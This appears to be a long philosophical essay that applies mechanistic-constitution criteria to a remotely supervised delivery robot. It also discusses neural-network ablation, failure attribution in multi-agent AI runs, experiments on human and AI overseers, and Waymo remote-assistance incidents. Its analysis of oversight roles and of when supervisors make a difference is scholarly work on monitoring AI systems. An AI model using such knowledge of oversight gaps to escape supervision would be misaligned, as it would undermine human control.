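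*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* proposes a constraint that leads to a similar result. The paper argues that a single intervention can show that a part is a component if it changes the part and the phenomenon at the same moment and acts directly on at most one thing at each lower level. If the part were not a component, something else at its level would have to make up the change in the phenomenon at that moment. Since things that change simultaneously can't cause one another, the intervention would have to act directly on both that thing and the part, which the constraint rules out.

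Jamming a wheel meets this standard because the wheel and the crossing stop together, but pressing "go" doesn't, because the press comes slightly before the robot moves. Kistler objects that only the first activity in a chain can pass, since he dates a change in the phenomenon from its beginning. On that dating, the camera passes instead of the wheels, because a false report acts directly on one part and starts the whole process. The operator is in the middle of the chain and fails either way. If passing is only sufficient for being a component, this doesn't count against the operator, but the paper also considers making it necessary, which would exclude him.

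### The verdicts compared

Every row of the table except the one where the operator is silent uses the original equations, in which he presses whenever a message arrives. The MM columns are based on the assumption that supplying the input counts as the top-down experiment.

| Candidate | MM, stronger reading | MM, weaker reading | MIE | Active route | NDC, whether it crosses | NDC, whether and how it was released |
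|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar | In | In | No verdict | In | Out | Out |
| Planner | In | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| Operator, no timeout rule | In | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| Operator, timeout rule in force | In | In | No verdict | In | Out | In |
| Log | Out | Undecided | No verdict | Out | Out | Out |
| Timeout rule, operator presses | Out | Out | No verdict | Out | Out | Out |
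| Timeout rule, operator silent | Out | Undecided | No verdict | Out | Out | Out |
| Wheels | In | In | In | In | In | In |

Some differences come from the criteria alone, because they remain when every criterion is applied to the same phenomenon, whether the robot crosses. MM includes the camera in the mechanism, while MIE gives no verdict on it, because MM accepts either inhibition or stimulation and MIE requires both. The two criteria differ on the operator under the timeout rule for the same reason. The two readings of MM differ about the log only in what they infer from a mixed result. These differences are not contradictions, because in each case one gives an answer where the other gives none.

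The only contradictions, where one criterion includes what another excludes, involve NDC. They arise when NDC is applied to a yes/no description of the crossing, which records only whether the robot got across. That is enough for the other criteria, which test whether a part helps the robot get from the kerb to the far side. But NDC concerns what the crossing consists of, and a yes/no description contains little information about that. If the description distinguishes the stages of the crossing, NDC can include the planner and the operator, and the disagreement about them largely disappears.

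The choice of phenomenon also changes the result of a single criterion. Under the timeout rule, MIE does not settle whether the operator is part of the mechanism if the output is whether the robot crosses, but it includes him if the output is when the robot crosses. An investigator can therefore make the case for including him look weaker or stronger by leaving the crossing time out of the output or adding it.

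Other differences come from which candidate is tested or from the rest of the system. The operator's go signal can be a component when the operator's judgement isn't, although both are called "the operator". The planner passes MIE alongside an operator who gives the go signal whenever a message arrives, but not alongside one who checks the road. A result for one part of a supervised system therefore holds only for the version of the system that was tested, including the operator's habits.

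## Procedures and operators who do nothing

The criteria were least helpful for the timeout rule, which never changes when the robot arrives at a kerb, and for the operator who stays silent. These cases are connected because the rule determines the effect of his silence. An operator who ignores the robot's message keeps it at the kerb if there is no timeout rule, but lets it proceed if there is one.

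### Three ways to classify a procedure

Procedures take different physical forms. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and so cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Designers can limit the weapon through hardware, such as a five-mile range that keeps it from reaching a city fifty miles away, or through software that switches it off an hour after launch. Commanders can also make it a rule to launch only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. All these limits narrow what the weapon can hit, but only the launch rule depends on people following it.

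One view is that a procedure is a standing condition, like the bicycle's bottom bracket. If standing conditions are background, the timeout rule is outside the mechanism. If they are components, the rule is inside it, but so are gravity, mild weather and the power grid that charges the robot's battery, because the modulation reading does not distinguish the rule from these.

A more promising view is that a procedure is a *constraint*, a term from classical mechanics for something that limits how other things can move. Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, give the example of an inclined plane, which restricts where a marble can roll. Constraints also make things possible. A skeleton limits where limbs can bend, but it gives the muscles something rigid to pull on. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*,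 treat a mechanism as an organised set of constraints that direct energy into useful work, as an engine's cylinder directs the force of burning petrol against the piston.

Bechtel and Bich adopt from Mossio and colleagues the idea that a constraint is not part of the process it constrains and stays the same while the process runs. On this view, a rule can belong to the mechanism without lying on the path from input to output. The robot's arrival does not change the rule. Under the earlier criteria, this counted against including the rule in the mechanism, but it is what we should expect of a constraint. Whether the rule stays the same depends on the timescale, since it is fixed during a twenty-second crossing but not over a year in which the manager revises it after near misses.

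Winning and Bechtel describe control as acting on flexible constraints. A driver controls a car from outside it by pressing the accelerator, which opens a valve that lets more fuel through. Bechtel and Bich add that a control mechanism has to measure something. In an old thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, until it breaks the furnace's circuit. Bechtel and Bich distinguish the strip's construction, which determines what it can measure, from its curvature at a given moment, which is the measurement.

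The same distinction applies to the two parts of the timeout rule. A clock starts when the robot sends its request, so the clock's reading changes at every kerb, like the strip's curvature. The stored setting that makes the clock release the robot after ten seconds is like the strip's construction. An investigator who tests "the timeout" as one thing will get different answers depending on whether she observes the clock or the setting.

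On the remaining view, a procedure is part of how the components are organised, and so not a component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions organisation separately from the components' activities when it describes what a mechanism explains. If "look at the video before pressing 'go'" only describes the order in which things happen, it is no more a component than the order of the letters in a word is one of the letters. The procedure still belongs in the explanation, because two robots with identical parts work differently if the clock can start the motors in only one of them.

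Winning and Bechtel hold that a system's causal organisation consists of its arrangement in space and time plus the constraints in force, which brings constraints and organisation close together. Whether the timeout rule counts as a constraint or as organisation still affects what an accident report contains. If the rule is a constraint and the mechanism consists of constraints, a report that lists the components and what each one did will include the rule. If the rule is organisation, the list will leave it out, and the report will need a separate account of how the parts were connected.

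### Procedures that exist only on paper

Suppose the firm's checklist includes looking for cyclists on the video before pressing "go". One operator works through it at every request. An engineer could delete the line about cyclists from his copy and see whether he stops looking for them. The robot's arrival also prompts him to read the checklist. His reading therefore passes both halves of MM, although the text stays the same when he reads it. The checklist is part of the mechanism through his reading of it, much as Otto's notebook is when he looks up an address.

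Another operator learned the checklist in training and no longer opens it. Editing the checklist would not change what she does, but retraining her would, so the constraint lies in her habits, not in the document.

In a third control room, the checklist stays in a binder and operators press "go" as soon as a message arrives. Removing the binder would not change the crossings. On all three views, the checklist is irrelevant to the crossings, because the process does not need it, it restricts nobody, and it does not describe how the work is organised. It may still be a component of something else, such as how the firm obtains its licence. By contrast, an unwritten understanding that operators press quickly when requests pile up can affect every crossing.

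### Keeping gravity and the power grid out

In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, Winning gives two criteria that separate control from other operations. The first, from Donald MacKay, is that a controller has a large effect on what another system does while supplying disproportionately little of the energy. The second is that this effect depends systematically on some condition that the controller detects.

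The power grid doesn't meet both conditions, because it supplies the energy. Gravity and the road detect nothing, although the road constrains the robot as the inclined plane constrains the marble. The clock meets both conditions, since a tiny signal starts the motors whenever ten seconds pass without an answer. The stored setting can count as part of the mechanism along with the clock, as the strip's construction does with the thermostat. So we can include the timeout rule in the mechanism without including gravity or the grid.

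This works only because the conditions identify controllers, not components in general. The robot's wheels don't meet them, yet they are clearly part of the crossing. The conditions are therefore best used only to decide which unchanging things to count as components, alongside the parts that pass the ordinary tests.

Winning mainly distinguishes *closed-ended* control, in which a fixed relation links input to output, from *open-ended* control, in which a controller chooses a response because it is appropriate. An explanation that relies on open-ended control is not fully mechanistic unless it also explains how the controller does this. For example, saying that an enzyme does whatever would best help a cell to respire is not a mechanistic explanation. The timeout rule is closed-ended, but an instruction to "intervene whenever necessary" is open-ended, so a firm that explains its robots' safety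 by citing that instruction has not yet described a mechanism.

### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe a supervisor as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, they authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, their responses help to train the system. Wood follows military usage, in which a person in the loop takes a direct part in the system's decisions, while a person on the loop can always override a system that runs without their input. If nobody can guide or override the system after launch, it is "off the loop".

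Baum and Laux argue that the person in the loop has a constitutive role, like a gate that the process must pass, and that the person on the loop has a corrective role, like a switch that can redirect it. On a widely used scale of automation, a computer that acts if a human approves is at level five, and one that gives the human limited time to veto is at level six. Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind between these two levels, the same difference that the timeout rule makes to the robot's operator. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction for supervising AI systems in less critical tasks.

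A person can hold a position on the loop while asleep, so Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared for the role and able to consciously monitor the system and intervene. *Meaningful human control* (2021) similarly argues that giving people final authority is not enough if they cannot use it.

### Four silent operators

Suppose the timeout rule is in force and the sensors have missed a cyclist who is visible on the video. The operator does nothing, the clock runs out, and the robot crosses. This could happen in at least four ways.

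In the first case, the operator watches the video, thinks the cyclist is about to stop, and decides to let the robot go. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and he has done all but the last. A top-down experiment, in which the robot arrives at a kerb, would detect his eye movements and his judgement. However, if an experimenter stops him from looking, the robot still crosses, but if she changes his judgement from "safe" to "unsafe", he refuses and the robot waits.

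Whether the supervisor's judgement counts as part of the mechanism therefore depends on what we compare it with. MM includes it, because some change to it changes the crossing. MIE gives no verdict, because preventing the judgement altogether makes no difference. There is no active route through him either, since the robot would have crossed in the same way if his screen had been blank. Baum and Laux agree that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the particular output, unless the system requires a sign-off. They add that watching still has a function, because it certifies the output and the supervisor would have prevented a defective one. That holds only as far as his judgement is good.

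In the second case, the request arrives with a dozen alerts, and the operator is still reading them when time runs out. In the third, he is watching a film on his phone, and in the fourth he is asleep. The assumption behind the table is that the operator in each of these three cases would have refused if he had looked at the video.

| What the operator is doing | Does the robot's arrival change it? | What happens if an experimenter prevents it? |
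|---|---|---|
| Watching the road and judging it safe | Yes | The robot still crosses |
| Reading the alerts | Yes | He refuses and the robot waits |
| Watching a film | No | He refuses and the robot waits |
| Sleeping | No | He refuses and the robot waits |

The film and the sleep show the same pattern as the timeout rule when the operator is silent. They make a difference to the crossing, but the crossing does not bring them about. The operator is not supervising, so a top-down experiment would detect only a man watching a film or sleeping before, during and after the robot's arrival. All four operators look the same from the robot's side, but the judging and the reading pass both halves of MM, while the film and the sleep fail the top-down half.

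### Whether an absence can be a component

The activities in the table are not the same as the operator's failure to refuse. Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, discusses the extent to which omissions are things a person does. When a child playing hide and seek keeps still, her not moving is an action, because she is holding her body in position. An operator who deliberately keeps his hand off the "stop" button may be doing something similar. But most omissions are not identical to anything the person does. If Al forgets his plan to walk with Tom and goes jogging with Sue instead, his jogging is not the same thing as his not walking with Tom. Sue's invitation may have caused the jogging without causing the omission, and the jogging may be fast, which the omission cannot be.

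Clarke prefers to say that absences are not things of any kind. If they were, we would have to say where they are and how many there are. For example, we would have to say whether the sleeping operator's failure to refuse is located in the control room or at the kerb where his signal would have arrived. Without an answer, criteria that include a parthood condition cannot be applied to the failure. Mebius (2014), in *A weakened mechanism is still a mechanism*, points out that on the standard view only physically present entities and activities can be components. A gardener who does not water the flowers transfers no energy to them, so it is hard to see how the omission could help produce their death.

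However, Mebius also finds an absence in the mechanists' favourite example, long-term potentiation, which is the strengthening of connections between neurons. A magnesium ion blocks the channel of the NMDA receptor, and calcium can enter the cell only when the ion has gone. The ion's absence is therefore an intermediate cause of the strengthening, although the magnesium and the calcium do not interact. Biologists could hardly explain long-term potentiation without mentioning this absence.

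A mechanist could reply that the component is the expulsion of the magnesium, an ordinary event, and that the absence is its result. The same reply works for the operator with the alerts, because the robot's arrival gives him something to read, and reading it removes a refusal that would otherwise have stopped the robot. It does not work for the sleeper, because in his case the robot's arrival removed nothing.

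For this reason, it may not matter here whether absences are real. Tiehen argues in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* that an omission is the exemplification of a property defined by its causal role, which would make omissions real enough to be causes and effects. Even on this view, the sleeper's omission would be a standing condition of the crossing, since nothing in the process from kerb to far side brought it about.

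If we admit absences, we must also decide which ones to admit. The operator did not stop the robot, but neither did the manager, the passers-by or the mayor. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, address this by explaining why one thing happened rather than another. Barros (2013), in *Negative causation in causal and mechanistic explanation*, also uses a contrast to limit the number of causes. Suppose the same operator had refused to let a robot cross at the same kerb the day before. The operator's silence can explain why the robot crossed on one day and waited on the other, but the inaction of the passers-by cannot, because they did nothing on either day.

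This is a good way to choose among absences, but it selects what explains a difference, which need not be a component. Botterill and Lavelle's *The Absent Relata Problem* proposes combining such contrasts with an investigation of the processes that actually produced the effect. When the operator was asleep, those processes ran through the planner, the clock and the motors.

### The mechanism behind an omission

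Theories of responsibility must account for omissions. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, extends guidance control to them by proposing that the mechanism leading to an omission is the one that leads to what the person does instead. In one example, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he cannot be bothered to help. The mechanism that led him not to help is the one that led him to keep walking.

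This proposal gives an investigator something to examine even when there was no supervision. For the operator with the film, it is whatever led him to watch it, which may well have been responsive to reasons. That mechanism can be the right one for judging his omission, even though it is not part of the mechanism that produced the crossing. The proposal is harder to apply to the sleeping operator, because he does not sleep for reasons in the way that John walks for reasons.

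Fischer adds the condition that the outcome must depend on what the person does. In a variant of the example, sharks would have eaten John before he reached the child, so he may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. The corresponding question for the robot is whether a refusal would have stopped it. If the data link was down, the robot would have crossed whether or not the operator was watching. An engineer can check this by sending a refusal and seeing whether the robot waits.

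Fischer admits that he has no explicit theory of how to tell one mechanism or process from another and relies on clear cases. The mechanists' tests do not fill this gap for omissions, because they are meant to identify what produced the crossing, while Fischer wants to explain the operator's silence.

### Part of the capacity but not of the crossing

An idle supervisor could be considered part of the mechanism for the robot's capacity to cross safely, but not part of the mechanism of the crossing in which he did nothing. Barros's treatment of absences, as Mebius describes it, suggests this view. Barros takes a working mechanism as the baseline and uses the absence to explain why it failed. A match-striking device fails in pure nitrogen because oxygen, a background condition, is missing, and a gun may fail because it lacks a spring. Similarly, the supervisor would be part of the working safety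 mechanism, and his sleep would explain its failure.

A hypothetical example shows how far this proposal holds. Suppose that robots arrive at 1,000 kerbs and that at ten of them the sensors miss someone visible on the video. An attentive supervisor notices nine of the ten and refuses to let the robot cross, which leaves one dangerous crossing. A supervisor who looks up from his phone one time in three notices three, which leaves seven. A sleeping supervisor leaves all ten, as would having no supervisor.

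The proposal is right about the attentive supervisor. Arrivals regularly make him look and judge, and the robots would be more dangerous without him. This is true even though he may do nothing at 991 kerbs, and there is no active route through him at those kerbs.

The supervisor with the phone still contributes to the same capacity, but more weakly. Mebius objects that Barros's account of failure neglects cases where function is reduced but not lost. In type 2 diabetes, for example, the body still makes insulin, but not enough. Supervision, like other functions, is usually lost gradually.

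The proposal is wrong about the sleeper, because removing him would change neither the crossing nor the capacity. It is also wrong about the operator with the alerts. The robot's arrival produced his silence, so his reading of the alerts is arguably part of that particular crossing, even though he neither pressed nor refused.

A defender might reply that the sleeping operator is usually awake, and that a system has a capacity over months, not minutes. That is reasonable, but the defender then has to state the period. Over a year in which he slept through two shifts, the operator was part of what kept the robots safe, but on those two nights no robot in his charge could have waited for a cyclist that its sensors had missed.

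## Experiments that remove parts from real systems

Setting a letter to 0 removed a part from the robot's equations. Engineers can do nearly the same to a real neural network, because they can read and overwrite every number in it while it runs. They can also change one step in a software agent's work if they can restart the run partway through. It is harder to remove a person without disturbing the rest of the system, and it is impossible to remove a part from an accident that has already happened.

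### Overwriting parts of a neural network

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable, in the new mechanists' terms. Researchers break a network's behaviour into simpler operations, identify the units that perform them, and sometimes build a working copy. In one example, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied neurons that respond to curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They traced the connections feeding those neurons back to the input and set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce the same pattern. The hand-built curve detectors responded much like the trained ones.

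A strict mechanist might object that a mechanism has physical parts, whereas a network is mathematics that many different chips could run. Rabiza replies that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch" that leaves out physical details, which rarely affect the result. They do matter when a self-driving vehicle's processor is too slow to recognise an image in time, and they would also matter if the delivery robot's planner ran too slowly.

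Rebuilding a network shows that a certain arrangement of parts is enough for the behaviour. To test whether a part matters in the original network, researchers *ablate* it by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. This is MIE's inhibition experiment, and as with removing a kidney, other parts may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words) was ablated, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models but described it as noisy and imperfect.

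Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no part steps in at all. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They disturbed the core by measured amounts on a scale λ. At +1 a core neuron has its normal value for the statement, at −1 it has its value for a matching statement of the opposite truth, and 0 is halfway between. Then they measured how much each later unit r contributed to the correct verdict, and usually found a straight line:

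E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, and γ_r is a constant for how strongly the contribution follows the core's signal. Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 fitted such a line, and for 52 of those γ_r was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. Most of them push against the correct verdict in the intact network, and they push less as the core's signal fades. Removing the core therefore weakens their opposition, so part of the behaviour survives even though no unit has started doing anything new.

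The lines, fitted at three values of λ, predicted the response at two further values with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A unit that switched on only in an emergency would have stayed flat and then risen. The share of counterweights is probably lower across the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

The inhibition experiment underrates the removed part both when another part works harder to compensate, as a surviving kidney does, and when a counterweight merely stops resisting. Removing the core while holding the counterweights at their normal values would give a fairer measure. The λ scale also quantifies MIE's matching condition. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different λ for each statement, so two removals of the same neuron can be disturbances of quite different sizes.

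*Causal mediation analysis* can avoid this problem. It measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. A researcher runs the network on a true statement and on its false variant, copies the component's value from the second run into the first, and checks how much the verdict changes. Changing the input is enough to produce the copied value, so the matching condition holds automatically. The procedure resembles the older test for an active causal route, which fits Şerban's view that matched experiments find only mediators.

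### Whether the data single out one circuit

Researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a subnetwork that does a particular job. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested circuits in five models by removing them. Removing a circuit built from large components damaged an unrelated task about as much as the circuit's own task. Those components look like background conditions, as the heart is in the word-completion task. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their task, but varied from one example of the task to the next.

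Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every subnetwork. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of about 536 ways.

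They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and swapping values inside the intact network to see whether it behaved as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four tasks.

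The problem also appeared in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, though toy networks may exaggerate it. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the larger network's last few layers alone. For language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different wordings of the same task lead to systematically different circuits.

The 85 circuits are less of a problem for MIE than they seem. They passed a test of whether each *could* do the job with everything else deleted, as either kidney could. MIE tests whether each neuron lies between input and output in the intact network, and many neurons can meet that condition at once. The many possible interpretations of a neuron are a harder problem. If the data allow hundreds of accounts of what it computes, they can't show that two experiments produced the same kind of activity, except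 in the sense that the numbers were equal. The same doubt arises when an operator's press could be either an approval or a reflex.

### Finding the step that broke a run

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, each a language model with its own role and tools, which take turns at a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the mistake that matters by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t, and let τ^(i,t) be the run in which a correct action replaces it. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

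Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

If the failure is treated as the output, this definition covers MIE's inhibition experiment, which keeps the task, removes the mistake, and checks whether the failure goes away. The failed run provides part of an activation experiment, because someone set the task, and the mistake and the failure followed. But the run doesn't show that the task caused the mistake, which might have been a rare slip. Matching is trivial because the mistake removed is the one recorded. The definition leaves out stimulation, which would mean inserting the mistake into a run that was going well.

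Zhang and colleagues' definition is problematic because the actions after step t "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so the imagined change repairs the rest of the run as well as the one step. In the cleaner version in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the agents continue from the corrected step under their own policies. A run with two independent fatal mistakes then has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other, whereas the first mistake would be the decisive error under the earlier definition.

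Zhang and colleagues labeled their data from failure logs, without rerunning any of the systems. Three experts read logs from 127 systems, spent between 23 and 31 hours each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. A model that saw the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. The best method for naming the decisive step had the model read the log one step at a time, and it was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for picking a step at random. These figures are now out of date. *CatchBench* (2026), which also shows models the whole log, reports that GPT-5.5 found the decisive step 45% of the time and that the newest models still miss it in about half of the runs.

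High scores can also mislead. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always blames the last step is right 88% of the time on one set of failures and 96% on another. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to labelling finished logs at all, because a reader cannot tell from a log what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. The robot's logger is an example, since its entry precedes every crossing. They point to a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose makers replay a run up to a chosen step and inject one error, which comes close to the missing stimulation experiment.

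Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, carry out the inhibition half. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated shop, such as issuing refunds. When a run fails, another model reads the record and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to its exact state before that step, put in the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they also replay the agent's original action five times from the same point and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. They need this control because agents restarted at a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time.

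On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis note that a successful correction need not identify the original cause. Making the agent read a document it had skipped may rescue a run that went wrong somewhere else. So the experiment shows that a change at the corrected step *could have* prevented the failure. The same is true of the sleeping operator, whose refusal would have stopped the robot.

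### Experiments on human overseers

The simplest experiment on an overseer compares the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) made this comparison with people and an AI rating the same items. The majority vote of people alone was less accurate than the AI, but a hybrid of human and AI ratings beat the AI, with about 1.5 times the odds of a correct rating. Other results are less favorable to the human. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), only 24 of 80 people who saw an AI's prediction did better than the AI would have done alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

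The people in those studies may still have made a difference, since someone who overrules correct advice makes the outcome worse and so helps cause it. Equal accuracy with and without a person is also weak evidence that the person made no difference. Suppose a machine decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a supervisor corrects 40 of its mistakes and overturns 40 of its correct decisions. Together they also decide 900 correctly, although she changed 80 outcomes. To find out whether she is a component, an experimenter has to compare the machine alone with the pair case by case, because average accuracy only shows whether she is worth having.

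A person's contribution also depends on their place in the process. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which an AI recommends and a person decides, with one in which the person and the AI judge independently before a human approves the final choice. Across more than 50,000 human choices, the independent arrangement did better than advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The robot's operator works under the usual arrangement, since he receives the planner's proposal before he has looked at the road.

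A 1999 study helps to explain the difference. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it found that flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Because a supervisor does a different job without the machine, an experimenter can't measure the supervisor's contribution by testing the person and the machine separately and subtracting one result from the other.

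These studies mostly concern people who classify or rate things with time to think. ReplayRCA comes nearer to the operator's position. Its supervisors are AI models, though the design would also allow people. The models watched 87 recorded runs without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action, they could let it pass or replace it, with one replacement allowed per run. On the 62 failing runs, the best supervisor raised the success rate by 45.5 points over the control. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it read the complete records afterwards and knew that the runs had failed. This gap matters for accident inquiries, because an expert who finds the error in the record has not shown that a competent operator would have caught it live.

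### A single event that nobody can rerun

All these results are about types of events, describing how a network treats many prompts or how people with a certain screen decide many cases. Accident investigators usually want to know about one event.

On 12 January 2026 a self-driving Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

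The record shows the order of events and that a person answered the car's question. It does not show what the car would have done if the answer had been "Yes" or if no answer had come. Between the question and the car's departure, the person answered and another vehicle passed, and either event could have influenced the software. Waymo could test the effect of each by restoring the software's state and replaying the sensor data, once with the answer changed to "Yes" and once without the other vehicle.

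In another case, the record is enough to show the remote agent's role. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child before any remote agent had acted. An agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent was therefore part of the mechanism of the firm's response, but not of the collision.

Replaying a run can support claims about a single event only if the replay restores everything that affected the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a software agent's environment at 24 points and restored it from byte-identical copies. At each point, five restored copies behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the stream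 of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. The agents' final results had matched in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the fault.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, which repeats a run move for move, from replay that only has to give the same distribution of results. An investigator needs exact replay to say what would have happened. The other kind gives only a probability, but it may be all that is available when a company runs the model on its own servers. When one failed run in ReplayRCA was restarted two steps before the end with the agent's original action, the agent succeeded three times out of five. No number of repetitions can establish why the original run was among the failures.

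A human decision cannot be replayed exactly. The agent who answered on the day now knows the right answer. Waymo could show the video to twenty other agents and count how many answer "No". That would reveal whether the picture was confusing, but it would describe agents in general, not the one who answered.

Evidence about types can likewise fail to settle individual cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Waymo had told the regulator that it finished replacing the faulty software on 17 November 2025, so the fleet is a rough experiment in replacing one part. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents…* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it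 had identified came after that date. Those incidents show that the new software didn't end the violations, but not whether it reduced them, because we don't know how many school buses the cars met before and after the change. They also can't settle the Austin case, which came after the repair and in which a person had given the car a wrong answer.

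## From being a part to control and responsibility

Suppose an investigator has run every experiment she could want on the robot and its operator, and knows which things were components of the crossing. The philosophers who devised the tests never claimed that such a list would show who controlled the crossing or who is to blame for it. The case for thinking that it helps comes from joining their work to Fischer and Ravizza's:

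1. A person controls an action, in the way responsibility requires, only if it issues from that person's own mechanism and the mechanism responds to reasons.
2. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine different reasons and ask what the same kind of mechanism would have done.
3. To keep the mechanism the same, we have to know what belongs to it.
4. The tests for constitutive relevance tell us what belongs to a mechanism.
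5. So those tests tell us what to keep the same when we ask whether someone had control.

Many philosophers reject the opening premise, often because they think responsibility requires the ability to act differently. But anyone who uses the guidance control account already accepts that premise, so the argument depends on the steps about sameness and belonging.

### What has to stay the same

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions in full. A mechanism is responsive enough for responsibility if it meets both of these:

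- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible scenarios in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises the reason. These scenarios also form an understandable pattern.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one of those scenarios, the person does otherwise for that reason.

Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 might recognise that $5 million would be too much but not that $6 million would be. Nobody could make sense of that pattern, so her mechanism is not regularly receptive. Reactivity requires only one scenario in which the mechanism acts on a reason, because Fischer and Ravizza believe a mechanism that can act on one reason can act on any.

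Both conditions mention the same kind of mechanism because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A man decides to steal a bicycle, unaware that a neuroscientist is monitoring his brain and would have made him decide to steal it if he had shown any sign of deciding against it. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, since the neuroscientist never intervened. According to Cyr and Tognazzini's *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza separate the mechanism from the agent partly to accommodate such examples. The man cannot act differently, but his ordinary reasoning could respond to other reasons, which we see only if we leave the neuroscientist out.

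Suppose the robot's software contains an override that sends it across at busy times even if the operator refuses. The operator presses "go", so the override never runs. By the mechanists' tests, it is not a component of this crossing, and Fischer and Ravizza would leave it out for much the same reason they leave out the neuroscientist.

They treat events outside the body in the same way. In a variant of the example of John and the drowning child, the sharks are in a pen, and a man will release them only if John jumps in. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) defends the view that John is responsible for not saving this child, although he would not be if the sharks were already swimming free, because we should hold fixed what actually happened and disregard what a jump would have set off. Carl Ginet, to whom Fischer is replying, sees no difference between the two cases, since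 John could not have saved the child in either. The corresponding cases for the robot are a data link that was already down and one that would have failed as soon as the operator sent a refusal. Engineers can tell these apart, but that doesn't settle whether the difference matters morally.

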